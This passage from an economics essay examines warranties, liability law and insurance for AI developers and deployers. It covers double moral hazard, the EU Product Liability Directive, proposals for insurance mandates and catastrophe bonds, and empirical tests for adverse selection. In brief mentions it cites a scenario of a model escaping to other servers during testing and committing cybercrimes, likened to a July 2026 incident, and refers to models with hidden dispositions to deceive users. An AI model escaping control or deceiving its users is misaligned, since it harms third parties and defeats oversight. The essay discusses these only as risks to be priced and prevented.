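In *Double Moral Hazard*, Coricelli and Luini tested warranties as a signal of quality with six students in Siena, three playing sellers and three playing buyers. Only the seller knew whether a product was good. In 27 pairings, sellers offered a warranty on all 18 good products and on three of the nine bad ones. All three warranted bad products came from rounds in which a warranty cost the seller of a bad product 400 instead of 1,000. That fits the theory, but so few people and pairings provide only weak support. The researchers also fixed the quality of each product, so the test provides no evidence about incentives.

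A promise needs some enforcement. *Satisfaction Guaranteed* (Andreoni, 2018) found in experiments that a satisfaction guarantee could let honest sellers overcome moral hazard, even with minor legal or reputational enforcement. Buyers must also notice the promise before they choose. *A reexamination of the "lemons" market* (Crocker, 1986) cites evidence that consumers rarely read and compare warranties before buying. Companies that rent a model for their own products have lawyers who read the contract, so a warranty should work better as a signal to them than to individual users.

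### Proving that the model failed

Buyers may rely on one AI system to check another's work, and the checker may share its blind spots. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, analyses this problem for firms that use AI to provide expert services, such as legal advice. He writes the chance of proving a failure as:

*θ* = *θ*₀(1 − *ξκ*)

Here *θ*₀ is the chance of proof when the checker's errors are independent, *κ* is the share of the AI's errors that are common to many models, and *ξ* is the extent to which the checker shares them. The promised payment must be at least the loss divided by *θ* to compensate the client fully on average. If *θ*₀ is 0.8 and both *κ* and *ξ* are 0.5, *θ* is 0.6 and the payment must be about 1.7 times the loss. If *κ* and *ξ* both rise to 0.8, it must be about 3.5 times the loss.

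Bauer expects *κ* to rise as AI improves, because progress removes random errors first. He cites research on more than 350 language models that found highly correlated errors among the larger and more accurate ones, even when different companies built them. His own parameters are assumptions, not estimates. He excludes tasks with a mechanical check, such as whether a program compiles or a formal proof is valid.

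Courts may refuse to enforce a payment large enough to make up for failures the buyer can't prove. Bauer reads US law as limiting an agreed payment to roughly the loss itself. English courts ask whether the payment is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest, and have allowed a default interest rate of four times the normal one. In the example with one provable failure in ten, the payment must be at least 500, or about nine times the buyer's loss of 56, which a US court would probably call a penalty. English courts do not apply their proportionality test to terms that adjust the price, so they might enforce a bonus for good results but not an equivalent payment for failure.

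### When the deployer's care matters too

In the discussion so far, only the developer affects the chance of failure. In practice, the deployer may affect it too, by fine-tuning the model (training it further on its own data), writing the instructions that accompany each request, and deciding how closely its staff check the answers. If the developer pays for every failure, the deployer has less reason to do these things well. Economists call this double moral hazard, a term taken from *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985), which analyses the best warranty when buyer and seller both affect how a product performs and neither can see what the other does.

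Suppose a failure costs the deployer 100, and the model fails in 60% of projects if neither side takes care. Each side can cut the failure rate by 25 percentage points at a cost of 12.5. Smaller cuts cost less, in proportion to the square of their size. The best outcome is for both to make the full cut, but each will cut only in proportion to the share of the loss it bears.

| Share of the loss the developer pays | Developer's cut, in points | Deployer's cut, in points | Failure rate | Losses plus cost of care |
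|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 | 35% | 47.5 |
| Half | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35% | 41.25 |
| All | 25 | 0 | 35% | 47.5 |
| Each side can see and enforce the other's care | 25 | 25 | 10% | 35 |

The best warranty in this example covers half the loss and still falls well short of the best outcome. If the same incentive led the developer to cut failures twice as much as the deployer, the best warranty would cover two thirds. Partial coverage is therefore not by itself a sign that a seller lacks confidence in its product.

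No contract between the developer and the deployer can do better if it depends only on whether the model failed, because the deployer sheds whatever part of the loss the developer takes on. According to Wehrt, John Kambhu proved this in 1982 for any rule under which the buyer receives exactly what the seller pays. Both sides could bear the full loss if the developer paid its 100 to an outsider. But a deployer that received nothing would have little reason to report a failure, and the two could avoid the payment by agreeing not to report it.

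There is an exception if each side can only be careful or careless. Suppose a failure causes a loss of 100. The developer's care costs 16 and prevents 40 failures in every 100 projects, while the deployer's care costs 12 and prevents 30. The developer is careful if the warranty pays at least 40, and the deployer is careful if it bears at least 40 of the loss itself, so any payment between 40 and 60 makes both careful. Wehrt attributes a result of this kind to a 1988 paper by Winand Emons, and objects that it depends on care having only two levels. The objection applies to AI because a deployer's supervision can vary from reading every answer to reading none.

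Hidden types complicate this further. *Hidden actions and hidden characteristics in warranty markets* (Mann and Wissink, 1990) treated the two problems together. *Monopoly Provision of Product Warranties* (Tan, 1988) summarises a 1986 paper by the same pair, which found that products with larger warranties cost more but might be either more or less reliable. In Tan's model, a monopolist cannot see how much each buyer values a working product or how carefully the buyer will use it. Products with larger warranties are more reliable if the quality the seller provides matters most, but less reliable if the buyer's care matters most. In the second case, the buyers who most need the product to work choose the smaller warranty because they intend to take good care of it.

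A hospital that checks every AI summary might therefore sensibly choose a cheap contract with little cover, while a careless firm chooses a generous one. Someone comparing failure rates across customers could then wrongly conclude that the model with the more generous warranty was worse. In these economic models, however, the buyer has the hidden type, and adding one for the seller would make the results even harder to interpret.

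Coricelli and Luini's second experiment tested whether a warranty makes buyers careless. A machine auctioned a durable product to three participants, with a warranty lasting zero, two, three or five periods. The winner learned the product's quality and then chose in each period whether to pay for maintenance. Owners of bad products maintained them 63% of the time with a warranty and 83% without one. For good products, the figures were 84% and 80%. Coricelli and Luini conclude that a warranty discourages owners from maintaining bad products, but in their regression the warranty's effect was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.40). The experiment did not test the seller's effort, because a machine made the first sale.

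Owners did take more care of good products (82%) than of bad ones (67%). AI deployers might do the opposite, since people tend to stop checking a model that is nearly always right. If so, better work by the developer would replace some of the deployer's own.

Ordinary warranties deal with the buyer's influence by dividing the product into parts. Wehrt observes that cover often ends if the owner opens the product, while parts deep inside it may be covered for longer. The equivalent for AI would be full cover for the model as supplied and less for a version the deployer has fine-tuned. When the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also see the instructions and settings, so a contract can make cover depend on them. The developer cannot see whether the deployer's staff read the answers before acting on them, so partial cover remains the main way to keep them careful.

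### What AI developers promise

Developers' standard terms contain little that resembles a performance warranty. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024, for example, offered its services to individuals "as is" and limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the fees paid in the previous 12 months. A limit tied to fees can rule out signalling. If the contract in the first example cost 40, the seller could not promise the 50 needed to deter imitation, even if buyers could prove every failure. Large customers can negotiate other terms, but outsiders seldom see them.

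Developers have been more generous about copyright. Between September and November 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each announced that they would defend certain business customers against copyright claims over their AI systems' output. Microsoft covered only customers who had used the content filters built into its products. This condition addresses double moral hazard because it gives customers a reason to take care, and Microsoft can check whether they used the filters.

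A warranty works unusually well for copyright claims. A lawsuit is public, so nobody has to prove that one was filed. The developer chose the training data and knows more about it than the customer does. The loss is a sum of money, and a large company can estimate and afford it. A disposition to deceive users or to leave security holes in code has none of these features. The copyright promises show that AI developers will accept some liability to win business customers, but they are not evidence that the models are safe.

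Third parties also sell performance guarantees. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for AI performance since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian start-up, introduced warranties for AI products in 2023. A third party that loses money if a model underperforms has a strong reason to test it well, unlike TRUSTe, which earned its fee whether or not the websites it certified were trustworthy. But the developer controls the quality of the model, and has less reason to prevent failures if someone else pays for them. According to Coricelli and Luini, one of Cooper and Ross's main observations is that warranties usually come from producers rather than independent insurers.

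### Why buyers accept disclaimers

Choi and Spier (2010), in *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?*, show why buyers may agree to waive compensation even when they know it will make the developer less careful. In their model, buyers differ in how likely they are to have an accident, and only they know their own risk. Competing firms choose a price, a payment for accidents and a level of precaution that buyers cannot see.

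Suppose a failure costs any deployer 100. Without precautions, 40% of high-risk deployers and 20% of low-risk ones have a failure, and there are equal numbers of each. A developer can cut either rate by up to ten percentage points. The cost is proportional to the square of the cut, and a ten-point cut costs 5 per customer. If the warranty compensates deployers in full, the developer will make the full ten-point cut. Leaving aside other costs, it then has to charge an average of 25 to break even, although a low-risk deployer costs only 15 to serve and a high-risk one costs 35.

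A rival can now attract the low-risk deployers with a lower price and less compensation. High-risk deployers will not follow if the compensation is low enough. Once competition settles, high-risk deployers pay 35 for full cover, and low-risk ones pay about 3 for a contract that covers only 17 of the 100. Because the developer owes low-risk deployers so little for a failure, it cuts their failure rate by less than two points. They suffer failures 18% of the time instead of 10%, but their total cost, including the losses they bear, is about 18 instead of 25. Across all deployers, the average cost rises from 25 to about 27.

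In this example, banning waivers would make the product safer and reduce total costs, but leave low-risk deployers worse off. The ban works because waivers solve the problem of hidden types among buyers by bringing back the problem of hidden effort by the developer.

This explanation only partly fits AI. It predicts that high-risk customers will buy full cover, whereas standard terms disclaim safety for everybody. It also assumes that a firm can take different precautions for different customers, which suits monitoring better than training a single model that they all share. Choi and Spier mention a simpler explanation by Abraham Wickelgren, in which buyers waive liability so that the price won't include the cost of future lawsuits.

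Buyers may also underestimate how often the product fails. Wehrt considers a case where they think the failure rate is a third of its true level. In the first example, such buyers would value full cover on an unsafe model at about 4, but the seller would have to charge 11 for it, so they would choose the model without a warranty. They might also choose the wrong model, because they would see little reason to pay more for the safe one.

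Courts do not always accept waivers. Choi and Spier describe a pilot, Joseph Mullan, who signed away his right to sue the maker of a kit aeroplane, built the plane and crashed it. A jury awarded him $155,000, but an appeals court found that he had been given a fair chance to understand the waiver and sent the case back. Like a deployer, Mullan had finished the product himself and helped to draft the contract. As Choi and Spier described US law in 2010, a seller of a new product generally could not disclaim liability for injuries to people, but could limit its liability for commercial losses. Most of a deployer's losses from a model failure are commercial.

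### What the EU directive changes

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) imposes something like a compulsory warranty for certain harms. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and replaces a directive from 1985 that did not clearly cover software. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer is liable for a defect whether or not it was careless, and no contract can exclude or limit that liability towards the injured person.

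The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes purely financial losses and damage to property or data used only for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim, and they need not have bought anything. A bystander injured by an AI-controlled machine therefore has a claim that a warranty between developer and deployer would not have given her. A deployer that loses customers because of a bad model still depends on its contract.

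Several provisions make failures easier to prove. A court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. In the first example, if such rules raised the share of provable failures from one in ten to one in two, the separating payments would start at 100 instead of 500, and a seller with 300 could again offer a credible warranty. Courts have not yet applied the rules, so nobody knows how much difference they will make.

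The directive also makes a firm liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, which gives a deployer that heavily fine-tunes a model a reason to be careful. A developer cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared only after the sale if the cause was an update, or a missing safety update, within its control. An ordinary warranty on the delivered product may not cover this work after the sale.

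A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for hidden dispositions, because if no existing audit could have found the fault, the injured person may receive nothing. But a manufacturer that declined to run an established test cannot rely on it, since the standard is what could be known.

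### Delayed and catastrophic harm

Warranties usually end long before the product does. *On the Limitation of Warranty Duration* (Emons, 1989) shows that competition can produce short warranties when firms cannot tell different kinds of customer apart. Wehrt adds that where courts do not enforce a promise about defects that appear late, the promise is expensive because the seller needs a large enough margin to stay honest. An AI model may write code with a security hole that nobody exploits for three years. If only a tenth of failures appear while the warranty lasts, the payment needed to separate safe from unsafe models rises tenfold, just as it would if buyers could prove only one failure in ten.

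The EU directive sets a longer limit of ten years in most cases and 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. Longer liability helps only if the developer still exists and someone has kept records linking the harm to a particular version of its model.

For catastrophic harm, the required payments become too large for a developer to make. Suppose an unsafe model causes a disaster in one of every 100,000 contracts, and buyers still pay 10 more for a safe model. The seller of the unsafe model would copy any warranty that promised less than 1 million per disaster. If every copy of the model has the same flaw, the disasters may also happen at the same time. A developer that owed 1 million to each of 100,000 customers would face claims of 100 billion at once, which would leave almost any firm judgment-proof. Most victims would probably be third parties, whom the warranty doesn't cover.

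## Does insurance make developers more careful or less?

A developer that could not pay for a disaster can buy insurance to cover it. The insurer then faces adverse selection, because the developers with the most dangerous models have the most reason to apply, and moral hazard, because a developer may do less safety work once the insurer pays for accidents. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2012) identifies seven categories of tools that liability insurers use against these problems. Scholars disagree about whether these tools can make an insured firm more careful than an uninsured one.

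### How a deductible sorts developers

A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that insurers who cannot tell how risky each customer is can offer a choice of deductibles and let customers sort themselves by risk.

Suppose small developers have assets of 100 and would lose 75 in an accident. Low-risk developers have an accident in 20% of years and high-risk ones in 40%. Both types dislike risk and value wealth of *w* at √*w*. If insurers could tell the types apart, competition would bring the price of full cover down to 15 for low-risk developers and 30 for high-risk ones. If insurers cannot tell them apart, every high-risk developer will ask for the policy that costs 15, and the insurer will lose money on it.

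Insurers can instead offer a choice between full cover for 30 and a partial policy that costs about 3 and pays 16 of a loss of 75. High-risk developers choose full cover because they expect to need it. Low-risk developers choose the partial policy and bear the other 59. Insurers can then tell the two types apart, but the safer developers end up with the least protection, much as low-risk deployers do in Choi and Spier's model of warranties.

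This outcome can be unstable if high-risk developers are rare. If they make up one in 20, a single full-cover policy for everyone would cost 15.75 each, and both types would prefer it to the two separate policies. But a rival could then attract the low-risk developers with slightly less cover at a lower price, and the insurer left with the high-risk developers would lose money. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that a competitive market may then have no stable outcome.

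Adverse selection depends on developers knowing their own risk, and they often know it only partly. Overconfidence can even reverse the pattern. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews evidence that overconfident people tend to go without insurance, while anxious people buy it and also take more care. Economists call this advantageous selection. Trout considers it unclear whether firms behave the same way.

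Governments can also require everyone to buy insurance. Trout (2024) claims in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that a mandate eliminates adverse selection. A mandate keeps safer developers in the pool, but the insurer still doesn't know which ones they are. If half of the developers in the example are high-risk, full cover at a single price costs each developer 22.5. The low-risk developers would be worse off than with the thin policy, and the high-risk ones would pay 7.5 less than their risk warrants.

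### Deductibles, premiums and inspections

In *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979), Steven Shavell studied two partial solutions to moral hazard. The insurer can leave the policyholder with some of the loss, and it can observe how careful the policyholder is.

Suppose an accident harms third parties and makes a developer liable for 100. The chance of an accident is 10% a year if the developer is careless and 5% if it is careful, and care costs 3. An uninsured developer that can pay the 100 will be careful, because care saves it 5 on average. If it buys full cover at a fixed premium, care saves it nothing, so it stops being careful, and the insurer has to charge 10 to break even. With a deductible of 60, care saves the developer 3 on average, just enough to cover the cost.

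If the insurer can observe how careful a developer is, it can sell full cover and still preserve the incentive to take care by charging careful developers 5 and careless ones 10. Inspecting every policyholder is expensive, but Shavell pointed out that an insurer can check only those who make a claim. In the example, it would investigate about one careful developer in 20 each year and refuse to pay any developer that had been careless. Policyholders also have a reason to avoid any losses that the policy excludes.

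### When the developer cannot pay

The comparison changes when a developer is judgment-proof, because liability alone gives it too little reason to be careful. For the same accident, the table compares a developer that could pay the full 100 with one that has only 20.

| Arrangement | What care saves a developer with 100 | What care saves a developer with 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 5 | 1 |
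| Full cover at a fixed premium | 0 | 0 |
| Full cover at a premium that reflects care | 5 | 5 |

Since care costs 3, insurance can at best leave the richer developer as careful as before. It can make the poorer developer careful only if the premium depends on how careful that developer is. The poorer developer has no reason to buy such a policy voluntarily, since it would be paying to protect other people from losses when it could escape liability for them through bankruptcy. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory.

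Shavell's other tools give this developer little reason to take care. The largest deductible it can pay is 20, which makes care worth only 1 to it. Threatening to refuse the claim if the developer was careless makes care worth 2, because a careless developer would have a 10% chance of losing its 20. The insurer must therefore judge the developer's care before the accident.

*Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules* (Huberman, Mayers and Smith, 1983) explains upper limits on insurance policies as a result of bankruptcy law, which already protects a firm from claims that exceed its assets. The firm therefore has little reason to pay for cover beyond that point. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* considers an AI disaster that kills a million people. Damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible policy, so further harm would make no financial difference to the developer.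 The article proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victims' losses and which a court could award after a smaller accident, while the developer can still pay.

Compulsory insurance also does little unless the law makes developers liable. If a developer owes nothing after an accident, its insurer owes nothing either, so neither gains from preventing accidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy report, raises this objection to the idea that insurance alone would make companies pay for the harm they cause.

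### Trout's case for a narrow mandate

Trout applies this reasoning to developers of the most advanced models. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, although AIUC did not fund the article. He starts with how careful firms are under liability alone, subtracts the care they stop taking once they are insured, and adds the insurer's efforts to reduce losses. Insurance makes firms more careful overall only if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard, which requires that firms were too careless to begin with.

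Being judgment-proof is only one possible cause of such carelessness, and Trout thinks it is a minor one for the largest developers. He asks whether they could pay about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. He thought smaller start-ups probably could not, and was unsure about OpenAI. Some of his figures are out of date. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, but a source told Reuters it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. A disaster that cost several hundred billion dollars could still bankrupt these companies, but commercial insurers could not cover most of it.

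He finds stronger reasons for carelessness elsewhere. Developers are racing for market share, and safety research is expensive to start and easy for rivals to copy. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, but each would bear only part of it. Founders of start-ups also tend to be overconfident, and the developer most willing to race ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

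Trout expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that harm people who aren't the developer's customers, since customers already put some pressure on firms to protect them. His example is a model that escapes to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 resembled this scenario. A developer may ignore such a risk for years because nothing has happened yet, but a premium makes it a yearly expense. Insurers also have to plan for rare disasters, and European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive the coming year with 99.5% confidence.

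The evidence from other industries partly supports him. According to the studies he cites, insurance against small, frequent pollution has sometimes made firms more careless, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks has reduced accidents. A study of American drivers found that safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount, and that monitored drivers then became 30% safer. By contrast, the American fund that compensates victims of oil spills gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. Like the fixed premium in the table, the tax gives companies no reason to be careful.

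An insurance mandate could therefore fail if it had the wrong terms. Trout compares two designs:

| | Design he expects to fail | Design he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | The few most advanced developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small accidents | Specified catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
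| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude the specified threats, such as biological weapons |
| Who may provide cover | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | Only financially strong insurers that no single developer owns |

Under the first design, the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which would have little reason to demand more safety. Under the second, ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell the cover. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. At that rate, a $200 million policy would cost $12 million to $20 million a year, compared with at most about $1 million for typical cyber insurance of the same size. He expects the market to fail above $500 million.

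Trout proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they don't, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly. A mutual has an advantage over an ordinary insurer because its members pay for one another's accidents. If five equal members share a $2 billion claim, each pays $400 million, so the other four have a strong reason to inspect the careless one. But the careless member pays only a fifth of the loss it caused, so the mutual still needs premiums that reflect risk. Members would also have to let competitors' representatives examine their most secret work.

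A mutual or a single insurer could also have reasons to keep standards low. Where a firm is liable only for negligence, courts often judge its conduct by usual practice in its industry. Research that raised this standard could make all the insurer's policyholders easier to sue. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless.

### What nuclear insurers could inspect

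Trout's main model is American nuclear power. He explains in his 2024 paper that the law makes a plant's operator strictly liable, makes it the only party victims can sue, and caps what it owes. American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on operators' liability insurance. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on what it finds.

The operators also formed a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose members must join an industry body that runs its own inspections. That body once gave a utility's board and the government regulator a record of warnings the utility had ignored. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

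The nuclear industry's experience is good evidence that insurers and competing companies can keep a dangerous industry careful. But the companies also faced a constant threat from the government regulator, which Trout lists among the reasons self-regulation succeeded. Nuclear engineers could also look for faults they understood, whereas a clean audit of an AI model is still weak evidence that it has no faults.

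### What went wrong in cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect AI insurance to repeat the failures of cyber insurance, which covers losses from attacks on computer systems. They think cyber insurers have done little to reduce their customers' overall risk in more than 20 years of selling coverage.

Insurers lacked data because most organisations did not have to report attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations. Past attacks were also a poor guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020, a sharp rise in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums.

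Insurers also couldn't easily tell which customers were careful. They relied on long questionnaires that missed important details, such as how a company had set up its encryption. Most premiums depended on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. In the earlier example, suppose an insurer recognises carelessness one time in five and adds 5 to the premium when it does. Being careful then saves a developer only 1 on average. A developer that could pay for its own accidents would be less careful with this insurance than without it.

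Competition kept insurers' checks weak, because customers and brokers disliked intrusive assessments. Shostack + Friends Blog, which belongs to a security consultancy, says insurers ask vague questions, find the answers expensive to check and may refuse a claim if an answer was wrong. Checks from outside can also fail, as when the consultancy's own insurer warned it about a serious software flaw that the consultancy did not have.

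Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers sometimes reduced their customers' liability instead of their risk. They supplied lawyers to supervise investigations after an attack, and some of those lawyers did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the information came up in court. The insurers then lacked the evidence they needed to learn which safeguards worked.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives insurers more credit. It argues that their reluctance to offer cyber cover in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, standard practice. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which safeguards work best. Both accounts can be right, because an insurer can require a specific safeguard without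 being able to judge how well a company protects itself overall.

Kenneth Abraham, a professor of insurance law, and Schwarcz have made a broader case against relying on insurers as regulators. Trout reports their argument that a deductible is an absence of insurance, since it leaves the policyholder with a loss it would have borne without a policy. They also point out that an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can charge a lower premium because it didn't pay for the improvement. But they accept that mutuals and specialised insurers can be effective. Trout's proposed monopoly would largely avoid the competition problem, so the remaining dispute is mainly about whether any insurer could measure a developer's risk.

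Deployers resemble the customers of cyber insurers because they are numerous and use AI in very different ways. The leading developers, like nuclear operators, are few enough for an insurer to study each one closely, but their risks are as hard to measure as cyber risks and change at least as fast. A narrow mandate could pay for much better inspections than cyber insurers carried out, but it would not by itself supply a reliable way to inspect a model. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer reporting laws such as California's SB 53, partly because such laws would produce data that both insurers and governments need.

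### The insurance market in 2026

In 2026, most insurance for AI accidents was still "silent", which means older policies covered the losses without mentioning AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing cyber, professional and general liability policies, whose premiums do not account for it. A fixed premium that ignores AI gives a company no reward for using AI safely.

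Underwriters may also underestimate the risk. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the US think tank CSIS, cites a report by The Information that American state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. It warns that many businesses cannot take on activities they are unable to insure. Losing cover also gives a company more reason to prevent accidents if it can pay for them itself. A company that cannot pay has little reason to be more careful, and its victims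 may receive nothing.

Several start-ups, including AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, are competing to price AI risk and sell dedicated cover, according to a post by an AIUC employee for the Institute for Law & AI. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer businesses coverage limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the industry cooperates on data, standards and tests. Insurers usually start with small policies and raise the limits as they collect claims data. Trout and colleagues expect this to fail for AI because the systems change faster than the data accumulates. They recommend a shared database of incidents, and premiums based partly on how a system performs in tests.

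They also recommend that insurers consider which standards an outsider has audited a customer against. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, sees an advantage in having insurers assess developers, because insurers risk their own capital, whereas an auditor chosen by the developer has a conflict of interest. The advantage is real, but cyber insurers also had capital at risk and still accepted questionnaires to avoid losing customers.

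Deployers face a further difficulty because so many use the same models. Three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. If those three have equal shares, a fault in one model could affect about 270 of every 1,000 policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at the model providers. A deployer could then insure against mistakes in its own software, but not against a hidden flaw in the model it bought.

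### Selling the risk to investors

For the largest disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest several alternatives to ordinary insurance, including catastrophe bonds. Insurers have used these bonds since the 1990s to pass the risk of natural disasters to investors. An AI developer could issue a similar bond and place the investors' money in escrow, an account the developer cannot spend from. If an event defined in the bond occurs, the money goes to the victims. Otherwise, the investors get it back with interest. Because the money is already set aside, victims can collect even if the developer is bankrupt.

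The interest rate would also put a public price on the developer's hidden risk. Suppose a safe investment pays 4% a year and investors lose everything if the event occurs. Investors who are indifferent to risk would demand about 5.1% if they put the chance of the event at 1%, and about 9.5% if they put it at 5%. On a $500 million bond, the higher rate would cost the developer about $22 million more a year, so it has a reason to prove that it is safe. Investors would still depend on auditors for most of their information about the model.

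Someone who represents potential victims, such as a regulator, would have to define the event that triggers the bond. One version of the proposal would leave the definition to each developer, on the assumption that investors would demand more interest if it were vague or weak. Investors would dislike a vague definition because they could not tell when they would lose their money. But they would accept a lower rate for a narrow definition that excluded most accidents, because it would make the bond safer for them, while victims would lose protection.

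The bond can also cause moral hazard. Once the developer has sold it at a fixed rate, investors bear the covered loss. Extra care then saves the developer money only if it lowers the rate on the next bond. Natural disaster bonds offer little guidance on this problem because the issuer of a hurricane bond cannot make a hurricane more likely.

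## How could data tell the two problems apart?

Suppose 40% of AI developers with full liability insurance have an accident in a given year, compared with 20% of those with partial cover. The gap could come from adverse selection, if the developers with dangerous models chose full cover, or from moral hazard, if full cover made developers less careful. Both problems make accidents more common where developers bear less of the loss, so the same ambiguity arises if models sold without a warranty fail more often than those sold with one.

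The two explanations have different consequences for policy. If half the developers have each kind of cover, the average accident rate is 30%. Limiting everyone to partial cover would reduce it to 20% if moral hazard caused the whole gap. If adverse selection caused it, the rate would stay at 30%, because limiting cover would not make the dangerous models safer.

### A correlation with two possible causes

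*Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (Chiappori and Salanie, 2000) proposed a simple test for hidden information and applied it to French car insurance. The test compares drivers who look the same to the insurer on everything it uses to set prices. If those with more cover have more accidents, they probably know or do something that the insurer cannot see. Matching drivers this way matters because city drivers, for example, might buy more cover and crash more often, but nothing is hidden if the insurer knows where they live and charges them accordingly.

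A positive correlation between cover and accidents shows that some information is hidden, but not whether it concerns types or effort. Chiappori and Salanie found no such correlation in the market they studied, which is evidence against both problems there but does not rule them out, because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose that without full cover, cautious drivers have accidents in 6% of years and other drivers in 8%, and that full cover raises anyone's rate by two percentage points. If only the cautious drivers buy full cover, both groups will have accidents in 8% of years, and the test will find no correlation despite the moral hazard.

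Later work on French drivers reached different results. Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, in *Asymmetric information in insurance*, extended the test to a wider range of markets and found a positive correlation in a French dataset. *Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection in Automobile Insurance* tracked drivers from 1995 to 1997 and found moral hazard that it could distinguish from adverse selection. French rules tie a driver's premium to past claims, which seems to lead high-risk drivers to choose less cover over time. In data from a single year, these drivers would raise the accident rate among people with limited cover, which could hide the effect of full cover on how carefully people drive.

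Uninsured AI developers could have the worst accident records even if insurance makes developers less careful, because insurers might refuse to renew cover after an accident. A researcher would need several years of data on each developer to see whether the accidents or the change in cover came first.

### Random loan terms in South Africa

An experimenter can separate selection from incentives by separately controlling the terms people see when they decide to sign and the terms they face afterwards. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, did this with a South African company that made small loans, typically for four months at about 200% a year. A high interest rate can increase default in two ways. It can attract riskier borrowers, who care less about the rate because they are less likely to repay. It also leaves borrowers with less of the gain if their plans succeed, so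 they have less reason to make an effort.

In 2003 the lender wrote to about 57,500 former clients and offered each a randomly chosen interest rate. 5,028 applied and 4,348 received a loan. After approving an application, the lender revealed the rate the borrower would actually pay, which was lower than the one in the letter in 41% of cases. It also promised a randomly chosen 47% of borrowers the same rate on any further loans for a year if they repaid on time. Clients didn't know about the lower rate or the promise when they decided whether to apply.

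| Borrowers compared | What differs between the groups | What a difference in default would show |
|---|---|---|
| Those who pay the same low rate after a high or a low offer | Who chose to apply | Selection |
| Those who accepted the same high offer and then pay a high or a low rate | The reward for repaying this loan | Moral hazard |
| Those with the same offer and rate, with or without the promise | The value of keeping a good record | Moral hazard |

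Borrowers who received the promise defaulted 13% to 21% less than average, depending on how Karlan and Zinman measured default. They infer that moral hazard accounts for very roughly that share of default. The rest is not necessarily due to adverse selection, since borrowers also default because they lose jobs or fall ill.

The evidence for selection was much weaker. Borrowers who had accepted higher offers defaulted slightly more in every version of the analysis, but the difference was never statistically significant. Selection may still have mattered. When Karlan and Zinman combined their three measures of default, the estimated effect of a higher offer was almost the same as that of a higher rate on the loan itself, and neither was significant. The strong evidence of moral hazard comes from the promise about future loans, which gave borrowers the same incentive that repeat customers give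 sellers in Klein and Leffler's model.

The choice of borrowers also made adverse selection harder to find. All of them had borrowed from the lender before and had good repayment records, so the lender had already screened out many bad risks. It also tried to reach new customers, but 8,000 letters to strangers produced almost no borrowers. A similar study of established AI suppliers could miss the adverse selection that newcomers cause.

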